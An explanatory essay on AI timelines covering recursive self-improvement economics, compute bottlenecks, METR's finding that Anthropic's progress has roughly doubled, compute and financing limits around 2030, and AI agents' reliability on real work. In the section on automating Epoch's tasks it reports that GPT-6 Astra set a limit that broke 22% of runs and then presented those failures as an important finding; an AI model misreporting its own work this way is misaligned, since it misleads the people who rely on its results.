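In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that it might not follow, because improvements also get harder to find. They ask when the feedback would produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the developer adds no people or training compute.

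### When does the feedback sustain itself?

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the chips can do twice as much research whenever algorithms become twice as efficient. The time to the next doubling of efficiency then depends on Davidson's r, the number of doublings per doubling of cumulative research. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AIs do that research twice as fast. So

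length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2.

The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Research for each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings, months | Total, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 12, 14, 17, 20, 24 | 87 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 12, 10, 9, 8, 7 | 46 |

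If r is 0.8, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is 1.25, Davidson's best guess for software, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. Real algorithms must reach some limit before then, but progress could speed up a lot first.

In practice, a doubling of efficiency may not double the research that AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three parts and find that the acceleration sustains itself if

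return to research × gain in research effort from abler AI × gain in ability from better algorithms > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, which corresponds to r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the staff and chips used for research have all grown about threefold a year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to keep its pace without more staff or chips, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, which takes a gain of at least about 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity only about 1.5-fold, so progress would slow if staff and chips stopped growing. At 20% per point, productivity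 would rise 2.3-fold and progress would accelerate.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is less than the gain they think AI already provides. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would imply a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation doesn't show which side of the threshold developers are on, though Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

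Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. For example, if a company's code uses half the capacity of its chips, AI engineers can at most double that usage. After that, progress depends on the parts of the research that AI helps with less.

### Can extra researchers replace compute?

The main objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have a tenth as much compute for experiments.

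How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. It is another way of expressing the ρ in Davidson's formula for combining tasks, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The table uses that formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, to show how much research output rises when labour increases and compute stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
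|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 time (no gain) | 1 time (no gain) | 1 time (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, so an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips must eventually end, however large r is. If σ is exactly 1, doubling labour raises research output by only 41%, and r must be above 2 for the acceleration to sustain itself. If σ is above 1, compute matters less as labour grows, and the threshold for r falls back toward 1.

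Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending on researchers and compute. In their main model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, σ came out at about 0. They had little data on research compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

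The two models rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. The history of the transformer suggests that they often can. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale but was already about sixfold in tiny training runs, so a researcher with few chips would have underestimated the advantage but still chosen the transformer. Other improvements may show up only in large runs, and nobody knows how common those improvements are.

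Better AI researchers might also choose more informative experiments and abandon failures sooner, so that each chip contributes more. The number of chips can grow too, because revenue from AI pays for more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on the compute bottleneck mixed. It cites a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. That route is slower than one through software alone, since factories take years to build. Another recent model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to rule out a compute bottleneck.

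A compute bottleneck is a much stronger objection to an explosion than to a modest speed-up. Even with σ at 0.5, ten times the labour makes research almost twice as fast.

### Why does a large coding uplift add so little?

At the start of April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. He thought overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because coding is part of engineering, engineering is part of research, and research is only one source of progress.

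We can calculate the loss at each stage. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30% of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else.

1. A July note by METR (2026) combines coding with other work by raising each to the power of its share of working time. Eight times as much code is then worth 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times as much research labour.
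2. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates the speed of algorithmic progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, 1.9 times the labour makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast.
3. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 1.4 + 1/3, or about 1.3 times as fast.

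Greenblatt finds any exponent on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to two estimates of how much AI sped up all of the staff's work that April: Greenblatt's 1.55-fold and the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff survey.

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress if labour is 1.55 times as fast | Overall progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
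|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 times | 1.34 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.18 times | 1.76 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.24 times | 2.09 times | 3.7 times |

Other estimates of the figure in the last column are higher. Greenblatt thinks the AI Futures Model implies about eightfold. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt thought that estimate was far too high.

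### How much faster do researchers work?

In Anthropic's own surveys, self-reported productivity gains from AI have risen steeply. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 the median researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. About two months later, the average reported gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold. The State of AI describes a poll of 130 research staff in which the median estimate was also about fourfold.

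Estimates of how much AI speeds up work depend heavily on how the question is asked. Greenblatt guesses that people at AI companies would need perhaps 3 to 20 times as long to do their current work without AI. But they have moved toward tasks that AI does well, some of them not very valuable, and toward tasks they couldn't have done alone. A better measure is how much faster people would have to work before they would be willing to give up AI, which Greenblatt estimates at 1.6-fold. AI-written code is also often less reliable, and engineers understand it less well.

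METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Previous METR research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's own survey of technical workers, designed to separate the value of people's work from its speed (METR, 2026), found gains of 1.4 to 2 times (Cunningham et al.).

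METR has also tried to measure the effect directly by paying open-source developers to do tasks they chose, with about half of the tasks done without AI. One METR study put the gain at no more than about 1.2-fold. But such trials now miss many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

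The trials therefore probably underestimate the speedup from AI, and the staff surveys probably overestimate it. The range between them is wide, and open-source developers may gain less than AI company staff with access to unreleased models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. The team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

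The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
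| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Adding recent internal models made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

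METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying the details could help other developers. Outsiders can assess the published benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR about what caused it and how long it might last, which are the questions that matter most for the feedback.

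If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, this requires AI to speed up labour by a factor of about 4.2. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives labour and compute equal weight and estimates a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but both are very rough, and earlier self-reports were probably too high.

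These estimates are all well below 40, so Anthropic's earlier estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling now looks too high. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

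Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report and the policy's wording that the company appears to have crossed it already. But the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so a company can meet the threshold on the strength of a forecast, before its progress has doubled.

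### Forecasts without the feedback

METR's finding makes the fixed rates of algorithmic progress in Cotra's 2020 report hard to defend for any forecast that starts in 2026. If effective compute would otherwise grow by 1.03 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a requirement four OOMs away would take almost four years to reach, or just under two at twice the pace. A forecaster who puts 4% of the probability on each of those four OOMs would have to raise the annual chance of arrival from about 4% to about 8%.

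AI speeding up its own development can't explain why progress outpaced Cotra's model before 2025, because AI did little of the research then. The speedup also doesn't change the compute requirement, so a forecaster who thinks the requirement is very high can still expect automation to take a long time.

Cotra now writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That is a much stronger claim than that the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast while still adding staff and chips, and not yet have reached the point where AI alone would keep the acceleration going. A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September suggested that developers hadn't reached that point. A model with no feedback now predicts progress that is too slow, but the evidence doesn't yet justify assuming that each speed-up will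 lead to a larger one.

METR's result also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to check and therefore the easiest to train AI on. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms without a similar acceleration in the broader abilities most jobs require. METR's result should therefore bring forward forecasts of automated coding and AI research more than forecasts of full automation.

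## What if compute growth slows around 2030?

AI research may be speeding up, but compute could soon grow more slowly. Part of its recent growth came from developers using a rising share of the world's AI chips and from the world spending a rising share of its income on those chips, and neither share can keep rising for long.

### How much room is left?

In its study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of leading AI chips grew 2.3-fold. A single run occupied about 2.5% of that stock. At those rates, that share would roughly double every year and reach 100% in five or six years. Longer training runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, but runs much longer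 than a year seem unlikely.

A developer's total compute has a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, which is hard to imagine unless AI is already making the whole economy grow much faster.

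### Power, chips and construction times

In 2025, Epoch AI thought the growth in training compute could continue until 2030. The largest run would then use about 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025 used, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. The cluster would need about 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, which only the largest power plants can generate. Developers could meet this demand by spreading a run over several sites and by adding their own gas generators or solar panels with batteries.

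Power hasn't stopped the expansion so far. OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects at least 10 GW in 2027, though that would cover all its work rather than one training run. Chip production has also kept up. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older Epoch AI report, projected 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalent chips for training by 2030, enough for a run of between 10^29 and 5×10^30 FLOP. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents for all uses.

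Time may be the more worrying constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists what a developer has to do at each level of investment and how long it takes.

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
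| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They would rather see what one expansion earns before funding the next, so longer projects also mean longer waits between investment decisions. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be smaller, since xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

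There is little sign of this slowdown yet. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, roughly three times that of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant decline in the growth rate since then. These figures are consistent with the argument about lead times, because new chip factories would become the main constraint only at several times OpenAI's current spending.

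### Can developers keep raising the money?

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned in October 2026 to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects that year. In January, the planned total had been about $640 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests a construction problem rather than a shortage of money.

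Such sums use up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. According to The Information, the main bottleneck is capital rather than compute.

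Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term, based on Anthropic's financing. The company announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly that much. About $34.5 billion of the lending pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection, which is also repaid last.

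Anthropic's case shows that a fast-growing developer can borrow several times its revenue. But a supplier that profits from the sale guaranteed most of the money, so if AI revenue falls short of expectations, that supplier loses both a customer and the money it guaranteed.

The Bank of England is worried about links of this kind, and in November 2026 it described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The Bank put the largest cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that these companies' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with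 good credit ratings.

Share prices had fallen sharply that autumn as investors worried about the prospects of AI companies. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports that the Bank of England nevertheless thought prices still looked high on some measures and depended heavily on AI earning the expected profits. Epoch AI's more confident assessment dates from August, before the worst of the fall. Finance seems the most likely of the possible limits to cause a slowdown before 2030, because investors can change their minds within weeks, while most of the data centres and power plants that will open in the next two years are already under construction.

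### "Soon or much later"

The chance that AI automation arrives in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) effective compute gains that year. If growth suddenly slows, the yearly chance falls, even if the forecaster's view of how much compute automation requires hasn't changed.

The following example uses the same bell curve as before, with a median requirement of 10^35 FLOP and a standard deviation of 5 OOMs. Effective compute stands at 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2026, without arrival, and grows by 1 OOM a year until the end of 2030. There are three versions of what happens next:

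- **No slowdown.** Effective compute keeps growing by 1 OOM a year.
- **Only hardware slows.** Spending stops rising, so physical compute grows only as chips get cheaper, by about 1.3-fold a year. Algorithms keep improving threefold a year. The total is about 0.6 OOMs a year.
- **Both slow.** Algorithmic progress falls in proportion to the growth in physical compute, and the total is about 0.2 OOMs a year.

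| Chance of arrival in | No slowdown | Only hardware slows | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2028 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2029 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 2030 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2031 | 9.4% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 2032 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| 2033 | 9.1% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| 2034 | 8.4% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 2035 | 7.4% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 2036–2040 | 21% | 22% | 9% |
| after 2040 | 4% | 19% | 50% |

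If both slow, the median date for automation moves from the end of 2032 to the end of 2040. The yearly chance of automation peaks in 2030 and then drops by almost four fifths. Automation has a 31% chance of arriving in the four years to 2030, a 19% chance in the following decade, and a 50% chance after 2040.

A slowdown that starts after 2030 therefore moves the median by eight years without changing the probability of a short timeline. Once 2030 has passed without arrival, the chance of arrival in the next five years is 14% if both kinds of growth have slowed, but 63% if growth has continued. An earlier slowdown does make a short timeline less likely. If investors pull back and both kinds of growth slow from the start of 2029, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 31% to 17%.

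A real slowdown would probably be more gradual than this. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and developers can train new models with the compute they already have.

### Would algorithms slow down too?

The second and third versions differ only in what happens to algorithms, yet their median dates are more than six years apart. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out the case that algorithms would slow as well. They forecast METR's time horizon and assume that progress in algorithms depends only on how much compute researchers have for experiments. The derivation goes as follows:

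1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A.
2. The yearly increase in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
3. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
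4. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
5. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. So

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

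To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so any difference should come from compute. A single value of γ fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider two families decisive.

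The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven.

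Under the assumption about experiments, AI researchers can't make algorithms improve faster without more compute, however many of them a company has. This rules out a self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model holds only until such an acceleration begins. They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But it counts only OpenAI's human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't address what happens when AI does the research.

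### Progress without more hardware

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, takes the compute objection seriously but finds it unconvincing. It argues that more capable researchers could run experiments faster as well as choose better ones. It also argues that if the formulas that make compute a hard limit held in other sciences, adding researchers would at some point stop helping altogether, which doesn't seem to have happened in any field.

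The recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR doesn't attribute to faster growth in training compute, gives this view some support. It counts against a model in which only compute drives progress, but doesn't refute it, because compute for experiments may have grown faster than compute for training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute is rising fourfold a year. The acceleration happened while hardware was plentiful and growing, so it doesn't show how far AI researchers would get without that growth.

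In an earlier study, CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University) expected better algorithms and more efficient hardware to keep AI advancing, but probably not by enough to fully offset slower growth in computing power.

In Thomas Kwa's model, published by METR, a slowdown can come too late to matter much. Growth in compute falls from 2.6-fold a year to twofold in 2030, then gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Growth in human staff falls from 100% a year to 10%. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032, because AI is already doing much of the work by 2030. However, a slowdown to twofold growth is mild compared with the slowdown to 1.3-fold in the example above. Kwa thinks progress could still stall if growth in both compute and staff slowed around 2030 and researchers found neither better model designs nor new ways to turn resources into ability.

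## Does enough training compute mean most tasks get automated?

A developer with enough training compute would still need chips to run enough copies of the AI, robots for physical jobs, and ways to train AI on tasks that are hard to check before it could automate most tasks. The AI would also have to be reliable enough to work without close supervision, and firms would have to reorganise around it. Davidson's model and GATE calculate how many copies developers could run, but they treat the other requirements crudely or leave them out.

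### How many chips would replace 100 million workers?

The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers, according to a figure cited by Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Suppose that an AI doing one of their jobs needs as much computation as a human brain. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, puts this at 10^15 FLOP per second, as Cotra did, and one Nvidia H100 chip has roughly that speed. A chip can run for all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works about 40. But chips run AI models well below their top speed, and 30% is a reasonable guess for the usable share. Then

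chips = workers × (FLOP/s per worker / FLOP/s per chip) × (40 / 168) / 0.3,

which comes to about 80 million H100s. If the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 has since grown 2.6-fold, it is now around 50 million, and those chips also have to train models and serve existing customers.

The result is proportional to the computation each worker's replacement needs, and estimates of that computation differ enormously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second.

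| FLOP per second for each worker | Basis | H100-equivalents for 100 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | a tenth of Cotra's brain estimate | 8 million |
| 10^15 | Cotra's and Erdil's brain estimate | 80 million |
| 10^16 | Davidson's figure for AGI with 2020 algorithms | 800 million |
| 10^20 | low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimate | 8 trillion |

Li and Bye estimated the potential AI workforce without using the brain as a reference. They projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, calculated how many chips this would allow, and multiplied by the number of AI agents each chip can run at once. With today's best models, the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion. The brain-based estimate, which assumes 10^15 FLOP per second per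 worker, falls within the range for today's best models. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 170 million AI workers.

An hour of an agent's running time may not be worth an hour of a person's work. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel makes them much more capable. Erdil expects the compute needed per worker to rise as AI takes on harder jobs. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does.

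Chips are already scarce, and Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. But Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents is growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would make up a tenfold shortage in about a year and a half. A shortage of inference compute could therefore delay the replacement of workers by a few years. The delay could last decades only if an AI worker needs close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for compute, and today's agents already do skilled work with far less.

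### Work that is slow to practise

Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to a study that Erdil cites. Most other jobs involve physical work or being in a particular place. Developers can copy a trained model in minutes, but someone has to build each robot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that an ant with 250,000 neurons can walk over rough ground, while a robot that DeepMind trained in 2023 often tripped on a flat floor.

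Their main example is driving. They collected 31 predictions, made since 1940, of when cars would drive themselves. They judged 27 too optimistic and left the other four open. One cause of the delays was the difficulty of getting practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and could check the result of each one instantly. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had to collect experience on real roads, and after 14 years it still hadn't matched human drivers.

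Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people on the same roads. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had thought it uncertain whether AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people even by 2043. They were too pessimistic about ability, but right that automating driving would be slow. Waymo spent more than a decade on development and started in sunny suburbs with new roads laid out on a grid, and people still do nearly all the world's driving.

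Office work has a similar problem when nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. In a game, it is immediately clear whether the player has won. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

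Some of this gap reflects AI companies' priorities. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median salary of $133,000, but only about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly half that salary. AI companies therefore have more reason to train models to code than to write. That reason weakens once coding is largely automated, so progress on neglected tasks could speed up. Training models for work whose quality only becomes clear years later would still be harder.

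### How reliable is AI on real jobs?

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. Small gains in per-step reliability can therefore greatly affect whether a firm can let an agent work unsupervised.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them, and 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day's result were independent, even Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a work week only 16% of the time.

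In February 2026, Ho at Epoch AI gave AI agents three tasks from the staff's own work and estimated when agents would succeed at them.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for the GATE model | a working site with wrong results and missing features | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | so many errors that Ho would rather start again | late 2028 or early 2029 |
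| Publish a finished article on two websites | invented and missing footnotes | mid-2028 |

Ho found the last task mostly tedious, yet the agents did badly at it. Roboticists use the term Moravec's paradox for this pattern, in which things that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This paradox makes the remaining obstacles hard to predict. Ho also expects the job to change. If AI gets better at preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, staff will put more effort into asking good follow-ups during the recording.

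By October the test had grown to 11 tasks and six models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the work by the standards they use for employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart that was supposed to follow Epoch AI's style.

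Newer models didn't pass either. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

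The test covers a few tasks at one research organisation, so it can't show what share of the world's work AI can do. It is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't mean a firm can do without its staff, but not that automation is far off. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though this leaves out most whole jobs.

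### Erdil's case for decades

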